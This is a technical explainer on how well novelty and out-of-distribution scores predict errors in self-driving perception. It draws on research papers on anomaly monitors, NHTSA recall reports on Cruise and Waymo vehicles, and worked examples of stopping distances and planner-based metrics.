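A spurious cue is something that occurs with a label in the recordings but is not part of what the label means. Suppose that 99 per cent of the cars standing at the kerb in a training set are parked and empty. A network that labels every such car "parked" is wrong about only one in a hundred, so training does little to make it use subtler signs, such as a blinking indicator. It may then mislabel a taxi that is about to pull out, even though this is an everyday sight. Tests on other recordings from the same streets won't reveal much of this problem, because the cue is usually correct in those recordings too.

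In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) describe a simulated robot arm that had to put coloured blocks into bowls. They added an object that looked like a block or bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head beside purple blocks, and the arm's controller mistook the spatula for a block. They think spurious correlations are the likely explanation, but it is hard to be sure because the controller failed about 30 per cent of the time even without an added object.

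They also tested whether an autoencoder would flag the look-alikes. It flagged 51 per cent of 250 scenes with a look-alike and 24 per cent of 250 scenes with an object that resembled neither blocks nor bowls. By human judgement, it should have flagged all of the first group and none of the second.

### Wrong labels

Consistent errors in the training labels can also teach a network to make mistakes, whereas random errors tend to average out over many examples. If annotators regularly skip pedestrians more than 60 metres away, the network learns to treat them as background. It will then miss distant pedestrians with high confidence, and their novelty score will be low because the training images contain many like them. If the same annotators labelled the test set, the test will count these misses as correct.

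A label can also be correct but too coarse. Elhafsi and colleagues note that common driving datasets such as BDD100K do not distinguish working traffic lights from ones drivers should ignore.

### Ordinary objects in unusual relations

Elhafsi and colleagues cite a report of a Tesla whose Autopilot disengaged because of a truck carrying traffic lights, and another of a Tesla that braked for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. In both cases the detections were arguably correct. Elhafsi and colleagues call these scenes semantic anomalies, meaning unusual combinations of things that are each in-distribution. They differ from semantic shift, in which the object itself belongs to a new class.

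The team rebuilt both situations in CARLA, a driving simulator, and added scenes with a strange object in the next lane, such as an elephant or a boat. The simulated car followed simple rules and stopped for any stop sign its object detector found. Every edge case made it stop somewhere unsafe, for example on a freeway. A real car with a better planner might have handled some of them.

The table compares three monitors by the share of anomalies each caught and its false-alarm rate when no anomaly was in view. The first monitor is the Mahalanobis distance. The second, SCOD, estimates how uncertain the object detector is. For the third, software turned each camera image into a list of descriptions of what it showed, such as an image of a stop sign on a billboard, and a large language model, text-davinci-003, judged whether anything on the list might confuse the car.

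| Monitor | Stop sign on billboard | Traffic lights on truck | Strange object | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 94% | 84% | 100% | 22% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31% | 47% | 67% | 21% |
| SCOD | 13% | 63% | 7% | 7% |

The language model caught almost twice as many anomalies as the Mahalanobis distance at about the same rate of false alarms. SCOD did best on the trucks, probably because the object detector often failed to recognise the simulated truck, a Tesla Cybertruck, so these scenes also contained perception errors.

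The counting method makes all three monitors look better at catching anomalies than they are. They ran twice a second, and an anomaly counted as caught if there was an alarm at any point while it was in view. If a truck is in view for five seconds, a monitor that raises alarms at random on 20 per cent of its checks would catch it almost nine times out of ten. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because real alarms tend to cluster. But the language model's false-alarm rate in the truck episodes was 20 per cent, so some of its successes there may have been luck.

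The language model was little use for finding perception errors. In a separate test, Elhafsi and colleagues loosened the thresholds of the other two monitors, SCOD and the Mahalanobis distance, to give about 50 per cent false alarms. SCOD then caught 80 per cent of the object detector's errors, while the language model caught 9 per cent. The Mahalanobis distance caught 39 per cent, which Elhafsi and colleagues count as some ability to detect errors. But it also raised an alarm in 55 per cent of the cases without an error, so in this test an error was less likely when it raised an alarm than when it didn't.

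Language models can also miss what is abnormal about a scene. In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025), GPT-4o rated a stop sign on a billboard as normal and described it as an important safety reminder. It flagged one vehicle carrying a traffic light, but only because the vehicle was out of line. GPT-4o is old by now, and newer models may do better.

### Correct perception and wrong prediction

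Even when a car's software perceives a scene correctly, it may wrongly predict what happens next, because the same scene can develop in several ways. A driver who slows down with an indicator on may turn at the junction, or into a driveway just before it. If the software predicts the wrong turn, a monitor that looks for odd images or perception errors won't help, because the images are ordinary and the perception is correct.

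### The effect of exposure

Familiar scenes can account for most errors even if each novel scene is much riskier, because there are far more familiar scenes. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from a real fleet.

| | Scenes | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Novel** | 10,000 | 3% | 300 |
| **Familiar** | 990,000 | 0.1% | 990 |

A novel scene here is 30 times as likely to contain an error, but 77 per cent of the errors are in familiar scenes. More generally, if a share p of scenes is novel and a novel scene is r times as error-prone as a familiar one, the share of errors in novel scenes is

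pr / (pr + 1 − p)

With p at 1 per cent, r would have to be 99 for novel scenes to contain half of the errors.

Novelty would still be a useful guide for a reviewer. Checking the 10,000 novel scenes would find 300 errors, compared with about ten in the same number of familiar scenes, but would miss the other 990. The split also depends on the team's threshold for novelty, since loosening it moves scenes from the familiar row to the novel row.

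### Recalls over familiar scenes

When a company recalls its driving software in the US, it files a report with NHTSA describing the defect. These reports document some real failures, but they are the companies' own accounts. The ones discussed here do not mention novelty scores, so any view on whether a detector would have flagged the scene is an inference. The reports also cover only failures serious enough for a recall, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all errors happen in familiar scenes.

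On 23 March 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out of a stop, but then the rear section hid the front one. When the bus slowed, the software predicted that the front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it. The car braked too late and, according to The Robot Report, hit the bus at about 10 mph.

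The back of a city bus is a very familiar sight, so a novelty detector working on camera images would probably not have flagged the scene. The prediction component failed, and comparing its predictions with the bus's measured motion might have been more useful, because the rear section was slowing down in full view.

Waymo's 2025 school bus recall is an even clearer case, because the cars began to fail after a software change. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says that cars stopped or slowed for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, then drove on too early. The software already had features to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted what other road users intended to do, and afterward it sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in a priority vehicle's way and moved the car on.

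Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of buses. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. The cars had usually recognised the bus well enough to stop or slow down, but prediction and planning had failed. A detector that treated such scenes as familiar in July would presumably have done the same in September, when the cars started mishandling them. Waymo's engineers found the cause while analysing a rise in illegal passes, so counting the passes themselves helped them find it.

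Perception was partly to blame when a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley on 21 May 2024. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide:

- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface.
- Perception gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, in this case because the car was pulling over.
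- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The blog post *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024) suggests that the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble. It also asks how the low score for utility poles got through reviews, simulation and road tests. A pole in an alley is ordinary, so a novelty score for the object or the image would probably have been low. The unusual part was that a permanent object stood where the map allowed the car to pull over. Checking detected objects against the map might have caught that.

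Waymo recalled its software again in May 2025 over collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the regulator had cited seven such collisions and Waymo reported nine more, none of which caused injuries. Waymo blames either how its software detected the barriers or how it responded to them, but doesn't say which applied in each case. NHTSA's investigation also covered other incidents, such as collisions with parked vehicles. NHTSA wrote in its *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) that several of the incidents involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". It closed the investigation in July 2025, citing the May recall among its reasons, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

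Gates and chains are common at the entrances to car parks and private roads. A large gate might get a high novelty score if the training data contained few closed ones. Perception and a novelty detector are both more likely to miss a chain, because it takes up few pixels. With the lidar in the earlier example, pulses would be 7 centimetres apart at 20 metres, so most would pass above or below a thin chain.

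The 2026 recall over freeway construction zones is harder to classify. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Signs and cones are familiar objects, but a row of cones across a freeway may be much less common in the training data. A detector that compares whole scenes might have flagged some of these scenes, depending on how much freeway construction the recordings contained.

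### Recalls over unusual scenes

Some failures did happen in clearly unusual scenes. On 11 December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) reports that a Waymo car hit the pickup and a second Waymo car hit it several minutes later. Neither collision caused injuries. Waymo called the arrangement exceptionally rare and said the software may have predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly.

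A detector could have flagged this scene if its features captured the angle between the tow truck and the pickup. A detector that scored each object separately might have missed it, because both vehicles are ordinary on their own.

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. A flooded road could well get a high novelty score, but a general warning that the scene was unusual would have added little, because the car had already detected the specific danger. The failure was that the software did not then make the car stop. As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads.

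## How well novelty scores predict perception errors

The recalls show that cars fail in both familiar and unusual scenes, but not how much more likely errors are in unusual ones. To measure that, researchers need labeled test data, so they can compare each input's novelty score with whether the model got it right. Engineers sometimes just assume that novelty predicts error. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022), for example, identifies driving in environments too unlike the training data as a major hazard, and argues on that basis for a monitor that rejects unfamiliar images.

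There is good evidence that the average error rate is higher among novel inputs, which would make them worth reviewing. For a live warning, the novelty score must also separate the individual inputs that the model gets wrong from those it gets right, and the results on this are much more mixed.

### What a perfect OOD detector would catch

A weak result might only mean that the detector was poor, so Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect one. They used three collections of small pictures, two of everyday objects and animals (CIFAR10 and CIFAR100) and one of house numbers, and paired the ordinary test images of each with nine OOD sets. Three of these sets contained new classes, three contained the ordinary images after brightening, blurring or pixelation, and three contained adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to make a network fail. With two network designs, the 27 pairings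 gave 54 tests.

Guérin and colleagues knew which set each image came from, so they could flag exactly the OOD images and count the network's errors among them. They measured recall (the share of all the network's errors that were flagged) and precision (the share of flagged images that the network got wrong).

In the median test with new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors. It missed more under covariate shift and adversarial attack. All the missed errors were on ordinary test images.

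The 7 per cent depends heavily on how many novel images the test contains. Suppose the network gets all the novel images wrong and 7.5 per cent of the ordinary ones. If half the images are novel, the perfect detector's recall is 93 per cent. If only one in a hundred is novel, the same detector's recall drops to 12 per cent. This is the effect of exposure again, and driving on real streets probably produces a mixture closer to the second.

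Covariate shift also lowers precision, because the network still gets many of the altered images right. For example, Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs from CIFAR10. The network classified 93.7 per cent of the originals correctly, and the table gives its accuracies after brightening. The other columns are calculated from these accuracies for a detector that flags every brightened photograph and no originals, with equal numbers of each.

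| Brightness factor | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 20% | 76% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 45% | 88% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 62% | 91% |

At a brightness factor of two, the network makes three times as many errors as on the originals, so brightness predicts errors. But the network still classifies four out of five flagged pictures correctly. Setting the boundary of the distribution at a higher factor would improve precision, but the detector would then accept moderately bright pictures, including those the network misclassifies.

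### New classes and coarse labels

In the tests with new classes, the perfect detector's precision was always 1, because a network without the right label is wrong by definition.

The definition doesn't carry over to driving, where a label only has to be good enough for the planner. If a network's only labels are "car", "truck" and "bus", all three are strictly wrong for a street sweeper, but "truck" would serve well. Merging the three labels into "vehicle" would make the network's answer correct. The sweeper would then be a case of covariate shift rather than semantic shift, because it would no longer belong to a new class.

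A car's object detector can also leave things unlabelled. If it treats an inflatable Santa on a lawn as background, that is arguably correct for a network that only detects road users. Precision for new classes in driving is therefore below 1, and how far below depends on which mistakes the team counts. A deer labelled as a car would still be an error under most definitions.

### Novelty scores and softmax confidence

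A score that is good at finding OOD images may be bad at finding errors. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers often present OOD detection as a way to detect a classifier's errors, but then test whether a method can tell one dataset from another. The paper compares methods from several research fields on error detection. Its test images include wildlife photographs, biomedical images and house numbers, but no driving data.

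Their measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve, for which lower is better. A score ranks the images by confidence, and the system rejects every image below some threshold. The risk at that threshold is the error rate among the remaining images, and the area is the average risk over all thresholds. A method can do well by giving its errors the lowest confidence scores or by making the classifier more accurate.

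The table compares the maximum softmax probability (MSP) with the Mahalanobis distance, using a large pre-trained image network and CIFAR100. An unfamiliar subtype is a kind of object missing from the training pictures, even though they included its broader class.

| Test images | Average risk, MSP | Average risk, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted, for example by noise or blur | 6.9% | 8.3% |
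| Unfamiliar subtypes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| New classes, from CIFAR10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes, from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |

The Mahalanobis distance was better on these new classes and worse on everything else. There were exceptions. For example, MSP was slightly ahead when the new images were house numbers. Across all the datasets, Jaeger and colleagues found that softmax scores were the best or close to the best on every kind of test except new classes. No competing method beat them over the whole range of tests.

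The row for unfamiliar subtypes is probably the most relevant to flagged driving scenes, because a pedestrian in costume or an oddly shaped truck is an unfamiliar kind of a familiar class. If the result carries over to these scenes, a team looking for mistakes on such objects should start with the detector's confidence rather than its features' distance from the training data.

Rounding can easily lead teams to underrate softmax confidence. When one logit is much larger than the others, a computer rounds the winning probability to exactly 1, so such images can no longer be ranked by confidence. Jaeger and colleagues found that this happened to 82 per cent of the CIFAR10 images at the usual 32-bit precision. Storing the numbers at 64-bit precision raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95.

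Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors on finding OOD images and on finding errors, and the two rankings differed. Outside-the-Box, a monitor that flags any image whose features fall outside the range seen in training, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at finding OOD images. A buyer who relied on published OOD results could therefore choose the wrong monitor.

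They improved a simple version of this monitor by leaving out the training images that the network had misclassified. One of their networks got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, and such images can widen the range that the monitor treats as normal. Removing them, which requires no new data, raised the average recall for errors from 75 to 77 per cent and left precision at about 68 per cent.

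### Mahalanobis distance on street scenes

Results for the Mahalanobis distance are different on driving data. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) tested it on semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. They took three networks trained on Cityscapes, a dataset recorded mostly in German cities, and ran them on images from other cities and on three other driving datasets.

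For each class, they collected up to a million correctly labelled training pixels and computed the mean and covariance of the network's 19 output values. A new pixel's novelty score is the distance between its output and the typical output for the class the network chose. They then rejected pixels scoring above a threshold and varied that threshold to measure the AUROC.

The table gives the range across the three networks. Overlap is the average agreement between predicted and true regions, so higher means fewer errors.

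| Test set | Overlap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new cities | 80–82% | 0.88–0.89 |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe | 71–75% | 0.72–0.79 |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 53–69% | 0.61–0.69 |
| BDD100K, USA | 47–57% | 0.61–0.73 |
| BDD100K, Israel | 42–57% | 0.54–0.69 |

The networks made more errors on the less familiar datasets, as one would expect if novelty raises the average error rate. But the novelty score also predicted errors less accurately on those datasets. It worked best on new German cities, where the networks made the fewest errors, and for one network on the Israeli streets it was barely better than chance.

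The input to the formula probably explains much of this. The CIFAR100 comparison computed the Mahalanobis distance from the network's internal features, whereas Henriksson and colleagues used its final output. A pixel on the blurred edge between pavement and road has an unusual output because the network's confidence is low, so the distance behaves rather like softmax confidence. In a foreign city, the network may produce a wrong output that looks normal, and the distance then doesn't reveal the error.

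Henriksson and colleagues also set a hypothetical safety requirement that the average mismatch between predicted and true regions must not exceed 15 per cent, with the network still labelling at least half of the pixels. All three networks met this on Cityscapes while keeping at least 98 per cent of the pixels, but none met it on either part of BDD100K. The best network could keep half of the American pixels only if the permitted mismatch rose to 28.6 per cent. On several datasets, a stricter threshold even increased the mismatch for one network, which means the monitor was discarding good pixels in preference to bad ones.

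Some of these errors may be disagreements between annotators. The networks did much better on KITTI-360, which follows the Cityscapes labelling style, than on A2D2, which splits several broad classes into finer ones. Camera positions also differed. However, the experiment favoured the monitor by taking the range of thresholds from the smallest and largest distance in each test image, which Henriksson and colleagues say would not be feasible in a moving car.

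### Rare vehicles in Waymo's data

The Waymo paper *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) measures how recall changes with the rarity of individual objects. It uses the Waymo Open Dataset, which has 1,150 20-second scenes, and a detector that draws three-dimensional boxes around vehicles.

Their novelty score comes from a normalizing flow, a network that learns an invertible function f. The function turns the features x of ordinary objects into points that follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Since the density of a Gaussian is easy to compute, so is the density of the original features:

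log p(x) = log p_G(f(x)) + log |det(df/dx)|

Here p_G is the Gaussian density, and the last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. An object's rareness is −log p(x), so objects in sparse parts of the feature space score high. The Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class forms a single ellipsoidal cloud, whereas a flow can fit more complicated shapes.

Jiang and colleagues sorted the labelled vehicles by rareness into groups of 2 per cent each and measured the detector's recall in each group. Recall fell strongly as rareness rose, even for a detector trained on all the available labels. As a simple check, they also split the vehicles by size. Average precision, which reflects both missed objects and false detections and has a maximum of 1, was 0.90 for vehicles between 3 and 7 metres long, which made up 96 per cent of the total, and 0.60 for longer ones.

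This is strong evidence that a perception model makes more errors on rare objects, but two features of the test limit how far the result applies to cars on the road.

A detection counts as correct in the main experiments only if the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least 50 per cent, which is harder to achieve for long vehicles. Suppose a truck is 12 metres long and the detector draws a box of the right width and height around the front 5 metres. The overlap is 42 per cent, so the truck counts as missed. That would be a serious error for a car about to cross behind the truck, but much less serious for one waiting in front of it. The gap between 0.90 and 0.60 includes mistakes of this kind as well as vehicles that the detector did not detect at all.

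The recall figures also rely on boxes that people drew. Jiang and colleagues could compute the rareness of a missed vehicle because those boxes showed where it was. A car's software has only its own detector's boxes, so an object the detector misses completely gets no rareness score.

The rarest objects in the dataset included flatbed trailers, a truck's loading ramp and a motorcycle underneath a trailer. Some were boxes that annotators had drawn in the wrong place. A reviewer who starts with the rarest objects will therefore find some labeling errors, which are worth correcting but don't reveal a fault in the detector.

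### Errors that more data can fix

More training data helps with rare objects but not with hard ones, so Jiang and colleagues used a filter to separate the two. They trained five copies of the detector from different random starting points and measured how much the copies' predictions differed for each object. The predictions differ for a strange trailer because the training data contains few like it, and for a distant car because few laser pulses reach it. The filter kept only objects less than 50 metres away with more than 200 lidar points, for which the sensor data should be clear.

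They checked the result by counting large vehicles among the objects that each method selected.

| Selection method | Share of large vehicles |
|---|---|
| Random | 2.6% |
| Disagreement | 13.7% |
| Disagreement, with filter | 24.6% |
| Rareness from the flow | 30.6% |
| Rareness from the flow, with filter | 31.9% |

The filter nearly doubled the share for disagreement but made little difference to the flow, which was already selecting mostly by rarity. The 200-point limit suits vehicles, but with the lidar in the earlier example, a pedestrian 20 metres away reflects only about 170 pulses, so the filter would discard a person in costume at that distance as too hard.

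Jiang and colleagues then tested which objects were most useful for retraining. They gave the detector full labels for 10 per cent of the training scenes and chose up to 1,268 more objects, about 3 per cent of the rest, for people to label throughout each object's recording. Software labelled the remaining objects.

One method used the true labels to select vehicles that the detector had got wrong or was unsure about. It mostly picked difficult cases, and labelling them did not help the detector much. Choosing objects by rarity helped considerably more. The combined approach raised average precision on large vehicles by 31 per cent compared with a standard method that relies on machine labels, from 0.44 to about 0.57. With a labelling budget of 6 per cent, it matched a detector trained on every human label. Better labelling software accounted for part of the gain.

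A score that found every error would therefore be a poor way to choose training data, because it would fill the budget with distant and half-hidden cars. Rarity's success in retraining also doesn't show that it would make a good live warning, since errors on hard objects matter just as much in traffic as errors on rare ones.

### Warnings before simulated crashes

A wrong label may not affect the drive, so some researchers have tested whether novelty predicts driving failures. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) present a monitor called SelfOracle. It uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error, averaged over recent frames so that one odd image does not trigger an alarm. The threshold comes from a curve fitted to the errors in normal driving, which lets the user choose an expected false-alarm rate.

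Researchers tested SelfOracle in a simulator with three networks that steer from camera images. The networks had learned to drive in sunshine and could complete several laps in it without leaving the road. The researchers then added darkness, rain, snow and fog, alone or in combination, and recorded when the car hit something or left the road. SelfOracle had to raise the alarm several seconds before either happened.

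They report that SelfOracle predicted 77 per cent of these failures overall, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent in normal conditions. The detailed results for Nvidia's steering network DAVE-2 are less favourable. With one of the better autoencoders and a threshold meant to give 5 per cent false alarms, SelfOracle caught 149 of 196 failures, or 76 per cent. With a threshold meant to give 1 per cent false alarms, it caught 55 per cent of failures.

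At the 5 per cent setting, the false-alarm rate was 4 per cent in sunshine and 13 per cent in the unexpected conditions. In those conditions, a failure followed 33 per cent of alarms, compared with 2 per cent of stretches of driving without an alarm. Novelty was a useful warning sign, although the car stayed on the road after two out of three alarms. The true proportion of false alarms is probably higher, because the researchers left out repeats when false alarms came in a row.

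All the failures in this experiment happened in conditions that the networks had not been trained on. The test was about as favourable as possible for a novelty monitor, because there were no failures in familiar conditions for it to miss.

In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) included failures in familiar conditions by testing faulty versions of DAVE-2 in the sunshine it was used to. They created these versions by introducing mistakes such as wrong training labels or a badly chosen learning rate. The faulty versions produced 66 per cent of the study's 349 failures. The rest came from a sound network driving in unfamiliar weather or light.

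Their own monitor, ThirdEye, identifies the pixels that most affect the steering output and raises an alarm when this pattern of attention is unusual. One version reconstructs the pattern with an autoencoder, much as Chen and colleagues did with their masks. The version in the table measures how quickly the pattern changes. Each figure in the table is the share of failures the monitor caught, averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead. Each monitor used a threshold meant to give 5 per cent false alarms, applied to either the mean or the highest score within a one-second window.

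| Monitor | Severe weather and darkness | Weather only | Faulty network in sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle, mean score | 71% | 88% | 24% |
| SelfOracle, highest score | 87% | 98% | 74% |
| ThirdEye, highest score | 100% | 96% | 100% |

With its original mean score, SelfOracle caught most failures in unfamiliar weather but only a quarter of those in sunshine. Even these detections came late, as it caught 59 per cent of the sunshine failures one second ahead, 9 per cent two seconds ahead and 3 per cent three seconds ahead. In one example from Stocco and colleagues, the car missed a bend, and the reconstruction error crossed the threshold only once the car was off the road and the camera no longer showed a normal view of it, so the novelty was a result of the failure.

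Using the highest frame score raised SelfOracle's result in sunshine to 74 per cent, so how a team combines frame scores can matter as much as the score itself.

ThirdEye's perfect result in sunshine calls for some caution. Stocco and colleagues set its threshold using the non-faulty version of DAVE-2. A faulty network may have unusual attention patterns all the time, even when it is driving well, and a monitor that raised the alarm constantly would catch every failure. They suggest that the faulty cars had high uncertainty throughout, which would explain why the warnings were as good three seconds before a failure as one second before. A constant alarm would still be useful for finding a bad network before release, but it would not show which bend a good network was about to miss.

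The study's false-alarm figures don't resolve this. The paper says in one place that false alarms come from normal drives and in another that precision applies to the abnormal conditions. By its figures, about 30 per cent of ThirdEye's warnings in severe weather and darkness were correct, as were 69 per cent of its warnings for faulty networks.

### Average rates and single scenes

Novelty can track the average error rate closely and still predict individual errors poorly. Suppose a team ranks its inputs from most familiar to most novel, and the error rate rises in a straight line from 5 per cent to 15 per cent. If the team divides the ranking into 50 large groups, as Waymo's researchers did, and plots each group's error rate, the points will lie almost exactly on the line. The plot would make novelty look like a very good predictor of errors, but even at the most novel end, about 85 per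 cent of inputs would produce no error.

For a straight line that rises by b around an average error rate m, the AUROC is

½ + b / (12m(1 − m))

In this example, b and m are both 0.10, so the AUROC is 0.59, which means that a randomly chosen error will be more novel than a randomly chosen correct result only 59 per cent of the time. Even in the most novel group, the perception results will be correct for about 85 per cent of inputs. Grouping averages out other causes of error, such as distance and occlusion, but a monitor that assesses a single input can't do this.

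Novelty scores would predict errors better if the error rate stayed low for most inputs and rose steeply for the most novel ones. Tests on new classes come close to this pattern when any label the network gives a new object counts as wrong, which is why OOD detectors look best in them. Under covariate shift, the rise in errors depends on how far the network has generalised, as the brightened pictures show.

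How well novelty appears to predict errors also depends on what counts as an error. Strict definitions make novelty look like a better predictor, because unusual objects seldom have a label that fits exactly and are often hard to draw a box around. Counting only errors that could change how the car drives excludes many mistakes on unusual objects, but also many on ordinary ones, such as a ragged outline around a parked car. Whether this weakens or strengthens the link between novelty and errors depends on which group loses a larger share of its errors, which is likely to vary with the road and the vehicle's route.

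These experiments date from 2019 to 2024, and several of the networks were already old or small at the time, such as Nvidia's DAVE-2, published in 2016. A model trained on far more driving should handle more of the unusual inputs correctly, but it should also make fewer mistakes on ordinary ones. The percentages above could therefore be too high or too low for current driving models, and a team would have to measure them again on its own model, with its own definition of an error.

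## When a perception error becomes a hazard

A perception error affects safety only if it makes the vehicle do something dangerous or keeps it from doing something it should. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) argues that roboticists should judge unfamiliar inputs by this standard. Machine-learning researchers usually test a model on separate images and count its mistakes, but a robot uses its model in a loop. Each output affects where the robot goes, and so what its camera records next. A small error can grow over several seconds, or the next frame can correct it.

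Sinha and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of OOD. A distributional shift is a difference between the training data and the test data as a whole, which helps to explain changes in the average error rate. Functional uncertainty concerns whether a particular model is reliable on a particular input, much like the model scope of Guérin and colleagues. Reliability depends on how the robot uses the output, so it can make sense to measure it by performance on the task, such as how well a delivery drone lands. By that standard, placing the box around a parked van 30 centimetres too far to the left is not an error if the car still leaves enough room.

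### What decides whether an error matters

Whether a perception error becomes a hazard usually depends most on the car's planned path. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vehicle that the car's perception has missed. If the planned path leads into that vehicle, the two will probably collide, but the error makes no difference if the path leads elsewhere.

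Even an error about something in the path can be harmless if it ends early enough for the car to respond. Most automated vehicles have a tracker, which links detections from frame to frame. When the detector loses an object for a few frames, the tracker can estimate the object's position from its earlier motion. It can't do this for an object the detector has never found.

Another sensor may also correct the error, but only if the software relies on the right one. Antonante and colleagues describe a case in which the radar detects an obstacle ahead and the camera network misses it. The system might give the camera priority and discard the correct radar detection as false.

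Finally, the planner may choose a safe action despite the error. A car waiting at a red light will stay stopped whether or not it detects the people on the pavement.

### The same person on the pavement and in the lane

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v, takes t seconds to react once it has detected something, and then brakes at a constant deceleration a. Its stopping distance is

d = vt + v² / (2a)

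A car at 50 km/h needs about 21 metres to stop, given a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and hard braking at 7 m/s². Suppose a person standing in the lane comes into view 40 metres ahead, and the detector misses them at first. Suppose also that the car has no other sensor to help and can't steer around them. The last column of the table shows how long the miss can last before the car can no longer stop in time.

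| Speed | Stopping distance | Longest harmless miss |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9 m | 3.7 s |
| 50 km/h | 21 m | 1.4 s |
| 70 km/h | 37 m | 0.2 s |

At 50 km/h and ten frames a second, the car can fail to detect the person in 13 consecutive frames and still stop in time. If it fails to detect them in 20, it hits them at about 39 km/h. At 70 km/h, it cannot stop in time after even two missed frames.

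If the same person stands still on the pavement, 2 metres to the side of the car's path, the car can fail to detect them in every frame of its approach and still pass without hitting them. At 50 km/h, that is about 29 missed frames. A benchmark that counts missed detections would rate this drive worse than the one in which the car hit somebody after 20 missed frames.

Whether the miss was harmless depends partly on what the person on the pavement does next. At a walking pace of 1.4 m/s, they would reach the car's path in 1.4 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h covers about 20 metres. If they step off the kerb when the car is 20 metres away, and the car only detects them then, it can't quite stop before reaching them. If the car had detected them earlier and slowed to 40 km/h as a precaution, it would stop with more than 5 metres to spare.

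### Comparing the plans

In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) measure how much a detector's errors change the car's plan. They trained a neural network on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths from Boston and Singapore to predict where a car will go. The network's input is a map and the objects around the car over the last two seconds. It divides the surrounding area into squares 30 centimetres wide and estimates the probability that the car will be in each square at a given moment over the next few seconds.

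They run this planner twice, once with the true objects o* and once with the detected objects o, and compare the two sets of probabilities:

PKL = Σ_Δ D_KL( p(x_{t+Δ} | o*) ‖ p(x_{t+Δ} | o) )

Here x_{t+Δ} is the car's position Δ seconds after the current time t. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution Q departs from another, P:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_x P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

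PKL is zero if the detections are perfect or if their errors don't affect the plan, as when the detector misses a car in a nearby car park.

When Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles from each scene, PKL rose more if the missing vehicles were close or fast. The dataset's standard score barely changed. They also used PKL to rank the results of MEGVII, a leading detector at the time. In the worst scene, a phantom object made the truck ahead appear to be moving backwards, so the planner predicted that the car would stop. In the best scene, MEGVII falsely detected several pedestrians, but the car was waiting at a traffic light.

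Online workers then judged which of two sets of errors was more dangerous, and 79 per cent of 730 answers agreed with PKL rather than the standard score. The test used only 75 scenes, chosen because the two scores disagreed, so the figure doesn't measure how often PKL is right. Some comments also suggested that workers had misunderstood the task.

PKL measures how much a perception error changes the plan, not how dangerous the change is. Suppose a planner can only stop or continue. Given the true objects, it continues with probability 0.9, but a phantom object reduces this to 0.1. The divergence is 0.8 × log 9, or about 1.76. Now suppose there is a real pedestrian ahead. The planner should stop with probability 0.9, but the detector misses the pedestrian and the probability falls to 0.1. The divergence is again about 1.76, although the first error causes a needless stop and the second may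 cause the car to hit the pedestrian.

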